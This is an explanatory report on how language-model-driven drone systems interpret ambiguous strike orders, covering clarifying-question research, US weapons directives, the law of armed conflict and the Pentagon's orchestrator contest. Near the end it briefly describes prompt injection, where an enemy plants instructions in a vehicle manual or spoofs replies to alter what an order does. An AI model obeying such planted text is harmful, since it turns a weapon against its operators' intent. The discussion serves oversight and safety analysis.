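For a drone, this suggests attaching a current image to any question about a target. If two trucks have swapped places since the operator's last photo was taken, an answer of "the northern one" would send the weapon to the wrong truck.

SCOUT is better evidence about how people give orders and respond to questions than about how well machines ask. In most of the dialogues, a hidden experimenter with access to live video interpreted the orders and chose the replies, while another steered the robot. In the final experiment, software took over the conversation. Over the same number of dialogues, the software sent the Commanders more than twice as many words as the experimenters had, and the Commanders' vocabulary shrank by about half. Lukin and colleagues suspect that there were more misunderstandings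 and that people switched to simpler phrases. The software was far simpler than a current language model, and its speech recognition got a quarter of the words wrong.

### Choosing from a prediction set

KnowNo's guarantee assumes that a person who sees the right option will choose it. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomized trial that shows how wrong this assumption can be. The 450 participants each did one of three tasks: naming an object in a photo shown for a fifth of a second, identifying the emotion in an online comment, or classifying a name in a sentence. Some had no help, some saw the model's three best guesses, and some saw a conformal prediction set.

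The researchers matched conformal sets and fixed lists of three so that both contained the right answer about equally often. People were more accurate with the conformal sets in all three jobs, but not consistently faster.

On the emotion task, however, people who saw the prediction sets chose the right answer only 59 percent of the time, even though the sets contained it 92 percent of the time. So in at least about a third of cases, the right answer was in the set and the person chose something else. The model's own first choice was right 67 percent of the time, so it would have done better on this task without the person.

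People could also ignore the set and pick any other label, which matters when the right answer is missing. They chose from the set 92 to 99 percent of the time, close to the share of sets that contained the right answer. These similar totals don't show that people trusted the sets appropriately, because they may have left the set in the wrong cases. For objects the model recognised poorly, such as batteries and bandages, people with its help tended to do worse than people without it.

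These results are hard to apply to a robot that asks for help, partly because conformal sets helped people most when they contained a single option, and KnowNo doesn't ask in those cases.

The other difference favours the robot. People in the trial had to work out the correct label for each photo or comment, whereas an operator who gave an order usually knows what they meant. The trial's results therefore apply more to "Is that a truck?" than to "Which truck did you mean?" An operator answering the second question could still misread a description or match it to the wrong vehicle on the screen.

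*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) argues that there is no single best way for a person to use a prediction set. A set is the ideal summary for someone who wants the best worst-case outcome, but not everyone has that aim. An operator who sees two trucks listed also can't tell whether the model scored them 0.48 and 0.39 or 0.70 and 0.23. Showing the scores would help with a question about what the camera sees, but with a question about intent, it might only encourage the operator to agree with the model.

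### Menus, open questions and reading back

The wording of a question also affects which mistakes the answer can reveal. Suppose again that the operator orders the drone to destroy "the truck" and the camera shows two trucks.

| Form | Example | What the operator learns | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu | "I see a covered truck and an open truck. Which do you mean?" | The order fits two targets | A third truck that the model missed |
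| Open question | "Which truck do you mean?" | The order is unclear | What the drone has found |
| Reading back | "I will destroy the covered truck. Is that correct?" | What the drone is about to do | Another truck fits the order |

A menu is quick to answer, and the reply is easy for software to process. In SCOUT's second experiment, the experimenters sent messages using buttons and templates instead of typing them, and Commanders got through more instructions in the same time. But the model writes the menu and may leave out the option the operator wants. If the operator means a truck behind a hangar and that truck isn't listed, they may pick the closest option or assume the drone has already ruled it out. Wang and colleagues let the operator halt the whole operation instead of choosing, which prevents a wrong action but doesn't tell the planner which option was missing.

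An open question can bring out a reading that the model never considered. The people who played the robot on the spacecraft strongly preferred open questions. About half of their messages contained a question such as "what" or "where", and fewer than 3 percent offered a list of options. *Decision-Theoretic Question Generation for Situated Reference Resolution* (Gervits, Kadomatsu and colleagues, 2021), which analyzes the same dialogues, reports that people needed an average of 1.72 questions to resolve an ambiguity, when the researchers had expected about three. The tools had invented names, so the players often had no candidates to list. A drone that has already found two trucks does have candidates, and a question that leaves them out is harder for the operator to answer. The reply can also be ambiguous. If the covered truck were longer and the open one taller, "the big one" could mean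 either.

Gervits and colleagues add that a robot may not be able to use the answer to a broad question such as "What does it look like?" They recommend asking about a feature the robot can detect, such as colour, but this works only if the feature differs between the candidates. People asked about colour more than any other feature, even though only half of the kinds of tool varied in colour.

Unlike the other two forms, reading back an interpretation doesn't require the agent to notice that the order is ambiguous. When the drone in the earlier example was ordered to destroy "the supply truck", it was confident in the wrong truck and didn't ask. If it had been required to state its target before every strike, the operator could have objected. But the statement has to describe the target in new terms. If the drone only repeated the order by saying "I will destroy the supply truck", the operator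 would agree while picturing the other vehicle.

People may also agree out of habit, as users of coding agents seem to do with permission prompts. Suppose the drone's reading is right 80 percent of the time, and a hurried operator approves every right reading and half of the wrong ones. A "yes" then raises the chance that the reading is right only to 0.8/(0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5), or about 89 percent. If the drone instead offers a menu without marking a favourite, the operator has to choose an option rather than just approve one.

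The forms work better together. The drone could show a current image with both trucks marked, ask which one the operator means, allow "neither" and "I don't know" as answers, and then describe the chosen truck before firing. The "I don't know" option matters because an unsure operator who sees only two buttons will have to guess. None of these studies tested the full sequence, and it would take longer than a single question, which is a drawback if the truck is about to move.

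The final description may be most useful right after the operator has answered a question, when it seems least necessary. *Is That Clear?* (2026), an experiment from November, found that people who had answered clarifying questions felt better understood and reported less need to double-check the assistant's work, but didn't rate its responses as significantly more useful. An operator who has just told the drone which truck to destroy may likewise feel the matter is settled, even if the drone has matched the answer to the wrong truck.

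## What military policy and law require when there is doubt

When an armed drone finds two trucks but its operator mentioned one, military policy governs what it may do, along with the thresholds its designers set. The main US policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09. It requires a weapon to complete each engagement within a time, an area and other limits "consistent with commander and operator intentions". If the weapon can't, it must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input before continuing the engagement".

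This clause comes close to requiring a clarifying question, because the weapon must stop or ask rather than guess. If the radio link is lost, a drone can't obtain input from its operator, so it has to stop once it recognises the problem. A drone that only maximises expected payoff would fire on weaker evidence in the same position.

The clause sets a standard that developers must meet in testing but doesn't specify how the software should recognise doubt. The tests must be realistic and include "adaptive adversaries", which ought to cover an enemy who moves a canvas cover from one truck to another. A senior Pentagon official oversees work to set minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but the directive gives no figure.

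### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The first version of the directive dates from 2012. Paul Scharre, who led the group that drafted it, later annotated the new text for the think tank CNAS. The table compares the two versions of the clause.

| | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on an engagement | Time | Time, area, and other environmental and operational constraints |
| What testing must do | "Ensure" that the weapon stays within them | "Provide sufficient confidence" that it does |
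| If the weapon can't stay within them | Terminate or "seek additional human operator input" | Terminate or "obtain additional operator input" |

According to Scharre (2023), in *Noteworthy*, the wider limits prevent the department from fielding autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. He calls "sufficient confidence" a softer requirement than "ensure". It is also more realistic, since no amount of testing can ensure that a weapon never misreads an order. But the directive doesn't define how much confidence is sufficient.

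The change from "seek" to "obtain" matters when a drone's question goes unanswered. A drone that sends "Which truck?" and gets no reply has sought input but hasn't obtained any. The 2012 text probably implied waiting for an answer, since it put the request before the strike, but the new text is clearer. Dropping the word "human" makes little difference because the glossary defines an operator as a person, so software that passes orders to a drone can't supply the missing input on its own.

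A defence official quoted by DoD ManTech called the directive's 2023 update "a clarification, not a major change". Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive still allows waivers of senior review and leaves key terms ambiguous.

### Which intentions count

The clause on operator input is ambiguous. In the 2012 version, the commander's and operator's intentions applied to the timeframe, which suits a weapon that might circle for hours and attack after the battle has moved on. The 2023 version adds area and other constraints but doesn't mention the target's identity.

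Suppose the two trucks are side by side inside the permitted area, and the drone strikes within the permitted hour. On a narrow reading, it has met the limits whichever truck it destroys. On a broader reading, it must also destroy the intended truck, either because the choice of truck is itself an operational constraint or because the whole engagement has to match what the operator intended.

The broader reading fits the directive's purpose better. The directive is meant to reduce failures that could lead to "unintended engagements", which its glossary defines as force against people or objects that commanders or operators didn't mean to target. Destroying the wrong truck fits that definition even if both trucks belong to the enemy. The Federation of American Scientists quotes the 2012 directive's list of possible causes, which includes human error, "human-machine interaction failures", faulty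 code and enemy action. A misunderstood order fits well in the category of human-machine interaction failures.

### When the weapon doesn't know it is wrong

Even on the broader reading, a weapon can stop or ask only if it detects a problem. The drone ordered to destroy "the supply truck" fired on the wrong truck after calculating a 0.83 probability that it was the intended target. Nothing triggered the clause, because the strike matched the operator's intention according to the drone's estimate.

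This kind of failure can also leave a record that looks compliant. Suppose a drone receives 1,000 orders, 100 of them unclear. It detects 70 of the unclear orders and asks about each. It guesses at the other 30 and strikes the wrong truck in 15 cases. Its log shows 70 unclear orders, all handled as the directive requires, and lists the 15 mistaken strikes as ordinary engagements.

The first half of the clause offers some protection, because it doesn't depend on what the weapon detects. Testing has to give sufficient confidence that the weapon will act within the intended limits, so a drone that often misinterprets orders should fail. But a test with one truck on an empty range would show only that the drone can find a truck. The testers would have to include ambiguous orders and know which reading of each was right.

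The directive also requires a weapon's interface to give operators "transparent feedback on system status" and clearly show which actions they need to take. A display could meet that standard by showing that the drone is armed, locked on and ready. But the directive's general policy doesn't explicitly require the display to show that a second truck fits the order, or to describe the chosen target in new words before firing.

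An approved autonomous weapon needs a new senior review if changes to its algorithms, targets or environment take it outside what the reviewers approved. Scharre calls this added provision particularly consequential. Replacing the language model that interprets orders could require a new review, since a new model can interpret the same words differently.

### Human judgment without human approval

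The directive's best-known requirement is that weapons allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, from the think tank CSIS, and the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* both say that a person does not have to approve each strike, though people often think the directive requires it. In 2021, an army colonel who worked on defences against drones said that existing policy required a human in the decision cycle to authorise an engagement. The CSIS paper responds that he "is simply wrong".

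A commander may therefore exercise judgment by choosing the weapon, the area and the kind of target, then let the weapon find and attack the targets. The commander makes these choices before the drone has detected the second truck. If an ambiguity appears only when the drone's camera is over the airfield, the commander can't resolve it unless the drone reports back.

How much review a weapon gets depends on who selects its targets. The directive treats a weapon as semi-autonomous if it is meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, and as autonomous if it can select and engage targets itself. Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt.

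An order in ordinary language blurs this distinction. If there is one truck at the airfield, an operator who says "the truck" has selected the target, and the drone only has to find it. If there are two, the drone makes part of the selection when it picks one. The definition depends on how the designers intend the weapon to work, so one unclear order wouldn't change the weapon's category. But a weapon that regularly resolves unclear orders by itself is helping to select targets, which is what the senior review is meant to examine.

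The Pentagon isn't publicly known to use Claude or any other frontier model inside an autonomous weapon, according to the Congressional Research Service. But a model can still shape a strike from outside the weapon. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike should itself count as a weapon system. If an orchestrator misreads "the truck" and sends a drone exact coordinates for the wrong truck, the drone receives a clear order, and testing the drone alone wouldn't reveal the mistake.

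### The 2026 rewrite

The 2023 text may no longer be in force. On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which required the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and to review it every year. It isn't clear whether the Pentagon met the deadline, or whether any new version keeps the clause on operator input.

The memorandum gives only general guidance on what should change and doesn't discuss unclear orders. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command and operational authorities" and that are reliable and controllable. It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. That favours having a way to interrupt the drone, but a strike on the wrong truck may be over before anyone sees a reason to interrupt it.

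An earlier order gave reason to expect looser rules. It required AI vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models, and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* interprets this as implying that the department would reassess previous restraints. A week after the memorandum, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) wrote to the defense secretary to ask what would reduce the risks of a rapid update if it sped up fielding, shortened testing or curtailed human judgment over force. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, pointed to a more basic difficulty, the lack of agreement on what "autonomous weapons" means.

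Congress has some leverage over the policy. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* notes that the secretary must tell the defence committees about any change to the directive within 30 days. The Senate's version of the annual defence bill would also forbid the military to plan attacks with AI without "appropriate levels of human judgment". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate* points out that the bill doesn't specify what that judgment would look like. The bill would put the directive's vaguest phrase into law but leave the more specific duty to stop or ask in the directive, which a secretary can rewrite.

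### Doubt about the target

The law of armed conflict binds the people who use weapons even if the directive is changed or withdrawn. Its most detailed rules on doubt are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Attackers may target only fighters, civilians while they take a direct part in hostilities, and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

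Two of the rules are presumptions. Under Article 50(1), if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52(3) applies to objects normally dedicated to civilian purposes, such as a house, a school or a place of worship. If there is doubt whether such an object is being used to help the enemy's military action, the attacker must presume that it isn't.

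The second presumption may not help much with a truck. It should cover a bakery van, but an army lorry isn't normally dedicated to civilian purposes, and many trucks could fall into either category. Article 50(1) separately protects the driver if it is doubtful whether he is a civilian.

Article 57(2)(a) requires the people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that every target is a military objective and that the law allows them to attack it. Under Article 57(2)(b), an attack must be cancelled or suspended if it becomes apparent that the objective isn't military or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

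None of these articles gives a probability. When Britain ratified the protocol, it said that it understood the presumption about people to apply only where "substantial doubt" remained after an assessment of the available information, and that the presumption doesn't override a commander's duty to protect troops. An attacker can therefore fire with some doubt remaining, but converting "substantial" into 0.9 or 0.999 requires the kind of judgment about harm that L represents in the truck calculations.

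The articles also differ in what triggers them. The presumptions apply only when someone is in doubt, and the duty to stop applies only when a problem becomes apparent. A confident misreading triggers neither of these, nor does it trigger the directive's clause. The duty to verify applies even when everyone feels certain. If the operator of the supply-truck drone could easily have checked a picture of the chosen target before the strike, the drone's confidence does not excuse skipping the check.

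### The American position on the presumptions

The United States signed Additional Protocol I but never ratified it, so the treaty doesn't bind the country directly. But the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of armed conflict, considers the duties to verify targets and to cancel or suspend attacks to be customary law binding on all states.

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual*, as updated in 2016, stated that customary law contained no legal presumption of civilian status. A July 2023 revision now requires commanders and other decision-makers to presume that people and objects are protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives.

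The manual's rule is broader than the protocol's in one respect, because it covers all objects and not only those with a normal civilian use. If a drone detected an unidentified truck, the starting assumption would be that attacking it is not allowed. The manual doesn't specify how strong the contrary information has to be. It is unclear whether a model's score of 0.83 would "indicate" anything, because the score might come from the shape of the truck or from the model's tendency to choose the first vehicle on a list.

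The manual also places these duties on people, not weapons. This is consistent with Directive 3000.09, which requires those who authorise, direct or operate a weapon to follow the law of war. A drone's uncertainty therefore matters legally only through the people responsible for it. If the operator isn't shown that the software barely favoured one truck over another, the operator may have no doubt to resolve, and the people who chose to hide this have made verification harder.

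### Doubt about the order

The protocol's rules on doubt all concern what a target is, but an operator's order can be unclear even when the status of every vehicle is known.

| Rule | Doubt about the target | Doubt about the order |
|---|---|---|
| Article 50(1), presumption for people | Applies | Doesn't apply |
| Article 52(3), presumption for objects | Applies to normally civilian objects | Doesn't apply |
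| Article 57(2)(a), verification | Applies | Applies indirectly, if nobody has verified the truck the drone chose |
| Article 57(2)(b), stopping an attack | Applies once the problem is apparent | Applies only if it becomes apparent that the chosen truck is unlawful to attack |
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Applies if the engagement would exceed the intended limits | Applies on the broader reading of "intentions" |

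Suppose both trucks carry enemy ammunition and no civilians are nearby. The operator wants the drone to destroy the northern truck because an informer is hiding in the cab of the southern one. The drone has no data about the informer and destroys the southern truck. If only the operator knows about the informer, nothing in the drone's data casts doubt on whether the target is lawful, and checking the trucks' military use would not reveal a problem. The drone's software misinterpreted the order, and the directive is the only rule in the table that directly addresses that failure.

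Now suppose the southern truck belongs to a farmer. An intelligence officer has spent two days confirming that the northern truck carries ammunition, and the operator orders a strike on "the truck". If the drone picks the southern one, it attacks a vehicle that nobody has checked. Doubt about which truck the operator meant is therefore also doubt about whether the target is military.

In that case, Article 57(2)(a) can amount to a duty to ask. States generally understand "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military ones. If the link works and the truck isn't about to move, it is hard to call a ten-second question impracticable. But the duty falls on the people who plan or decide on the attack, and they can meet it only if the system shows them that there are two trucks.

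An operator who replies "the northern one" has settled which truck they meant, but they may know no more about its cargo than the drone does. Their answer therefore doesn't complete the verification, and a drone that treated every answer as proof that the target was lawful would be confusing doubt about the instruction with doubt about the target.

If attacking any of several military objectives would bring a similar advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. If both trucks carry ammunition, destroying either would bring the same advantage, and only the southern one is parked beside a clinic, the northern one is the lawful choice. The rule doesn't help to interpret an order, so a drone could apply it and still destroy a truck that its operator wanted to keep intact.

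Armed forces have long had procedures for misunderstood orders between people. US doctrine for close air support, in which aircraft strike near friendly troops, has the aircrew read back the target's location and elevation and any restrictions before attacking, even when the pilot feels sure. Readback works best with coordinates, which the person on the ground can compare digit by digit.

### What the UN talks have produced

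Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty with protocols on particular weapons such as blinding lasers. In 2019 they endorsed guiding principles, including one that people must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons because accountability can't pass to machines.

In a 2023 report, the convention's expert group was more practical, calling for operator training and for limits on the types of target a weapon can engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. The limits resemble those in Directive 3000.09. They confine a mistaken strike to a certain place and time, but they don't help a drone choose between two trucks in the same field.

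The group's 2025 working draft used the phrase "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Scharre notes that the United States has built its position around the directive's narrower phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment". For a drone with an unclear order, control could mean that the operator can step in after sending it, while judgment could end once the operator sends it. The difference matters less if the drone detects that the order is unclear and asks the operator.

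In November 2026, the treaty's 128 member states met in Geneva for a review conference. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that early in the week a clear majority supported a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. The conference works by consensus, so a single country can block a decision, and the wording became weaker during the final night. At about two in the morning, the draft still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument with "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both expressions, and they had been removed by half past three.

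Diplomats couldn't agree on a mandate to negotiate binding rules on autonomous weapons, the law professor Andreas Ziegler reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). The states agreed instead to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". The drafting will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Løvold is openly disappointed and writes for a newsletter whose publisher, Lex International, works on disarmament law, but his account of the basic result matches Ziegler's.

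The new instrument could still include a duty to stop or ask, perhaps worded more clearly than the American clause. Every negotiating state would have to accept it, including the two that removed stronger wording on the last night of the conference.

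## Who settles an ambiguous order to a weapon

Law and policy hold people responsible for a strike, but someone or something must first interpret the order. When a drone takes orders in ordinary language, the interpreter could be the commander who planned the mission or a small model on the drone that nobody is watching. Two American projects suggest how this work might be divided.

### The Orchestrator challenge

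The Pentagon's $100 million contest for an orchestrator opened on 13 January 2026. DIU runs it with the Navy and the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, and wants the software to accept orders by voice, text or touch. Companies go through increasingly difficult sprints and drop out if they fail one. The Decoder's *Musk's companies join Pentagon competition for voice-controlled autonomous drone swarms*, which relays Bloomberg's reporting, describes five phases over six months, the later ones including finding and engaging targets.

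Drone swarms are attractive mostly because they need fewer operators per drone. Ukrainian units use one operator per drone, and Defense One's *The Pentagon leans into drone swarms with a $100M challenge* points out that commanders can't spare that many troops.

Breaking Defense's *DIU offers $100M in prizes for voice-controlled AI-enabled drone swarm ‘orchestrator’* quotes two sample orders from the guidance for companies. The first, "place crafts 1-5 in echelon left", leaves little to interpret because it uses numbered vehicles and a standard formation. The second tells the vehicles to stay where they are, save their batteries and "wait for further tasking unless a threat crosses Line Bravo". Line Bravo is presumably marked on a shared map, but the order doesn't define a threat or specify what the vehicles should do if one crosses the line, so they might attack it or only report it.

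The guidance requires the software to work when the link to the operator comes and goes, and to show operators realistically whether they can reach the vehicles and what the vehicles are doing on their own, "preventing false assumptions of control". This is sensible because an operator who wrongly believes they can still call off a strike may approve one they would otherwise refuse. But an operator can know that the drone is out of contact and still be wrong about which truck it is heading for, because an accurate picture of the link doesn't show whether the drone interpreted the order correctly.

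It isn't publicly known whether the orchestrators will ask clarifying questions. Neither DIU's announcement nor the guidance that Breaking Defense quotes mentions such questions. The Breaking Defense article describes software that adapts its plan "without freezing up and asking the human for new instructions", but those are the reporter's words, not a requirement.

No results are public yet. On 19 November, ten months into a contest planned to last six, the Pentagon announced that the programme had advanced and that it would publish results at the end, according to Newsroom America's *Pentagon Advances Software to Let One Operator Command Mixed Drone Fleets* (2026). At least one successful entrant, Google, withdrew in February after an internal ethics review, according to Bloomberg's *Google Drops Out of Pentagon Drone Swarm Contest After Advancing* (2026).

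### Scout AI's truck

Scout AI filmed its Fury orchestrator in central California and released the video in February. After receiving the order to destroy the truck, a ground vehicle drove to its waypoint and released drones, one of which found the truck and blew it up. According to TechSpot, which drew on an interview in Wired, a model with more than 100 billion parameters planned the mission and delegated parts of it to models of about 10 billion parameters on the ground vehicle and the drones. Those models gave commands to the driving and flight software.

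A person probably approved the plan at the start and then took no part in the final seconds, although the evidence for the approval comes from the company, Scout AI. Scout AI states that Fury first submitted its plan to the commander for approval and that an operator supervised throughout. NextGenDefense, describing the company's video, also says Fury confirmed its orders before sending out the vehicles. TechSpot reports that the system carried out the strike "without real-time human intervention", which is consistent with earlier approval.

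The timing of the approval matters more for an ambiguous order. Scout AI says a drone identifies the target vehicle during the mission, and Fury then redirects the other vehicles by itself. So when the commander approved the plan to find and destroy a truck of a certain description, the drones hadn't yet identified one. If two trucks had fitted the description, the approval wouldn't have determined which one to destroy.

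The reports mention only one truck, so the demonstration doesn't show what Fury would do with two. They don't mention clarifying questions either. New Atlas' *Fury platform brings agentic AI to battlefield drones* explains that a commander could tell Fury to "find the red vehicle", and Fury could send other drones to search if it couldn't see one. But searching wouldn't reveal which of two red vehicles the commander wants. The system needs at least another year of development before it's ready for use, by the company's estimate, so the company may still add clarifying questions.

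### From the commander to the camera

Suppose a commander tells an operator to destroy an ammunition truck before it leaves an airfield. The operator tells an orchestrator, "Destroy the truck 500 metres east of the airfield." The orchestrator sends a drone, and its camera shows a covered truck and an open one.

The commander can settle the question before the drone takes off. The staff could photograph the truck and give it a target number, so that everyone orders strikes by number. The commander could also require the drone to hold if more than one vehicle fits the order, or authorise it to hit either. These measures depend on foreseeing the problem. A photograph from the morning may not help if the enemy has since covered the truck.

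The operator can settle the order by wording it more carefully, by answering a question, or by rejecting a plan that doesn't identify the truck. But this operator knows only that the commander wants the truck carrying the ammunition, and neither picture shows what is inside. The operator's best response to the drone's question would be to tell it to wait and then call the commander.

An operator can also point at the target. Breaking Defense reports that in a Pentagon experiment called Swarm Forge, held five days before the contest opened, a single operator designated the targets and left the details to the software. Three drones then hit three simulated tanks within seconds. If the operator marks the target on a live image, the wording of the order doesn't matter, as long as the mark stays on the right vehicle when it moves.

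Krishnan and Ting (2026), in *Drone-Megaddon 2026*, propose combining pointing and speaking. The operator first selects the drones on a screen, as in a strategy game, which removes any doubt about which ones should act. One layer of software turns the spoken order into a fixed set of commands, and another links a phrase such as "follow the red sedan" to a box around one object in the video. The box would let the operator check what the software chose, but it wouldn't show that a second red sedan also fitted the phrase.

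If nobody has settled the question by then, the orchestrator may guess. It has to turn the operator's sentence into something a vehicle can execute, and Fury does this with structured messages of labelled fields. An orchestrator might fill in the coordinates from an old image with one truck in it, and its message to the drone would not show that the original order was unclear.

Bloomberg's *OpenAI Tapped for Voice Control Tech in US Drone Swarm Trial* (2026) reports that OpenAI's technology would only translate commands in the contest and would have no targeting authority. Several officials told Bloomberg that generative AI should be limited to this role and shouldn't control what the drones do. This safeguard works when orders are clear, but if "the truck" fits two vehicles, software that translates the phrase into a single position has chosen the target.

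The orchestrator may instead pass the words on unchanged, since Fury gives each vehicle its task in natural language. The model on the drone then has to interpret them. In Scout AI's system, this model is about a tenth the size of the planner and may have less information about the mission's purpose. However, it has a better view and can see both trucks, so it is well placed to notice and report the ambiguity.

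The object detector can also settle the question, by leaving the open truck off the list that the other software works from.

The engineers made part of the decision months earlier. If the drone uses conformal prediction, the error level, calibration cases and prompt they chose determine whether it asks a question when there are two trucks. The operator may never have seen the error level, and the commander may not know that there is one.

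Engineers also wrote the default for a lost link, perhaps on a commander's instructions. If a drone finds two trucks and can't reach anyone, that default determines whether it holds, returns or picks one. The 2023 directive would require it to stop. The contest's guidance calls for software that can "function effectively" with an intermittent link, which a company could interpret as holding fire or completing the mission.

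An investigator asking why the drone destroyed the covered truck would find a different kind of record for each of these decisions.

| Who or what settled it | Likely record | What the record may lack |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | Written order, target list and limits | Any rule for a case nobody foresaw |
| Operator | Reply or approval, with the time | The image the operator saw |
| Orchestrator | Structured message with one target | The other candidates |
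| Model on the drone | Video and flight data | The reason for the choice |
| Object detector | List of detected objects | The truck it missed |
| Engineers | Settings and calibration cases | Any connection to this particular strike |
| Default for a lost link | Rule in the software | Everything the drone saw after losing contact |

Better logging would fill some of these gaps. The orchestrator could save every candidate it considered and its score, and the approval screen could save the picture it displayed. Flaherty reports in *Swarm control* that Scout AI already stores synchronised video, vehicle data and spoken notes from field tests so engineers can review what happened.

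A drone that explodes on its target destroys any recording it hasn't sent. In Scout AI's video, a second drone watched the strike and produced a report, which solves the problem when the link works. If the enemy is jamming the link, the attacking drone can't ask which truck to hit or send its recording. Strikes where no person could settle the ambiguity are therefore likely to leave the least evidence of how the software settled it.

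### The case against plain-language orders

In *AI and the Limits of Natural Language for Command*, a paper for the Australian Army Research Centre, Freestone opposes using language-model agents in any high-stakes military work. Freestone argues that human language evolved among people who sometimes cooperated and sometimes competed, so it is often vague or misleading, and listeners rely on context to fill the gaps. Programmers designed their languages for machines that can't do this, so each expression has one meaning and the program has to state everything the machine needs.

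An agent has to turn an order with gaps in it into exact commands, and it may lose the commander's intent in doing so. Freestone gives the everyday example of a request to book a flight "next Wednesday", which could mean the coming Wednesday or the one after. Freestone argues that the language people use to command models won't improve as the models do.

The evolutionary part of the argument explains little about the two trucks. The operator isn't trying to deceive the drone, and "the truck" would be just as unclear in a language that evolved for perfect honesty. The point about context is much stronger, because even a better model can't work out which truck this commander wants if nothing in the order, the scene or its other information indicates which one.

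Formal languages have a similar problem. Freestone describes military work on a battle management language, an unambiguous code for orders, and concludes that no such language yet works both between people and between people and machines. Even if one did, a person could enter the wrong position or number for the truck, and the order would then be unambiguous but incorrect.

A formal order does make the ambiguity easy to detect. An engineer can require a strike order to match exactly one object on the drone's list and to fail if it matches two. This rule doesn't depend on the model's confidence. It would have stopped the drone that assigned 83 percent confidence to the wrong supply truck, as long as the code put all trucks in one category. It wouldn't help if the detector missed a truck, and it would sometimes stop the drone when the order was clear enough.

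Engineers could put such a rule behind a plain-language interface. The operator could still say "the truck", but the software would not send a strike order until only one truck matched. So the ambiguity of ordinary language is a good reason to check every strike order, but it isn't enough to show that operators shouldn't use it.

Part of Freestone's evidence is also dated. The paper quotes an explanation that beginners found programming hard because a computer couldn't infer meaning from context or hold a dialogue to clarify it. Language models can do both, though not reliably. Freestone also describes agents as not dependable enough for consumers, but they have improved considerably since.

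Other parts of the argument apply directly to orchestrators. Freestone recommends that an army forbid agents to issue orders or to communicate with other agents, partly because misunderstandings can build up along the chain. Fury's planner does both when it assigns tasks to the models on its vehicles. In the example above, the commander's order passes to the operator, the orchestrator, and the drone, which then has to pick out one vehicle in the image. If each of these four steps keeps the intended truck as the target 98 percent of the time, independently of the others, and nobody catches a mistake, the drone will attack the right truck 92 percent of the time.

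Freestone raises another danger that clarifying questions can't remove. Language models receive instructions and information in the same form, so text an enemy plants in a document can work as an instruction. Fury reads the documentation for a new vehicle to learn how to command it, so a tampered manual might change what an order does. An enemy who can send the drone false messages could also answer its question about the trucks. Cryptographic signatures would help protect the answer, but someone would still have to check the manual.

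### Commanding machines like troops

The programme's sponsors focus first on the person giving the order. DIU quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who heads the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, as wanting people "to work the way they already command", in plain language and "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". Breaking Defense adds that voice commands suit troops in combat, who want their hands on a weapon and their eyes on their surroundings.

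This is a serious argument, because menus cause mistakes too. An operator under fire can tap the wrong truck or forget which screen sets the time limit. Plain language can also express orders that a menu's designers didn't anticipate, such as "leave the one by the fuel tanks until the others have gone". If the alternative is one tired operator per drone, or a form that takes two minutes to fill in, plain language might reduce the total number of errors even though it introduces some of its own.

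The weak point is the claim that people already command this way, because military orders are much more regulated than ordinary speech. Freestone lists call signs, standard vocabulary, brevity codes and set formats for orders, including one that always goes through the situation, mission, execution, logistics and command arrangements. Armies adopted these because plain language had failed them. "Echelon left" in the contest's sample order is part of this regulated language, and it is clear because everyone involved has learned it.

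The contest is also meant to let an ordinary member of the armed forces command a group of vehicles without special training. People with less training in phrasing orders will probably give more ambiguous ones. The software could compensate by asking for the missing details, but then the sponsors' case depends on how well it asks.

### Relying on questions

A third position is to keep plain language and build systems that ask when they are unsure, as KnowNo and later methods are designed to do. Freestone partly agrees, and recommends clarifying questions or backbriefs as a minimum safeguard for agents that plan or analyse, but opposes using agents for battlefield decisions. Freestone also expects users to learn from the questions and give more precise orders over time.

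The number of vehicles makes this harder. Suppose one operator directs 20 vehicles and each receives six orders an hour. If the software asks about 10 percent of the 120 orders, the operator gets 12 questions an hour, which is manageable. If it asks as often as KnowNo's kitchen robot did, in 67 percent of cases, that rises to 80 an hour, or one every 45 seconds. An officer quoted by Newsroom America said one of the programme's aims is to reduce the operator's workload, so a company that wants to win the contest has a reason to limit the questions.

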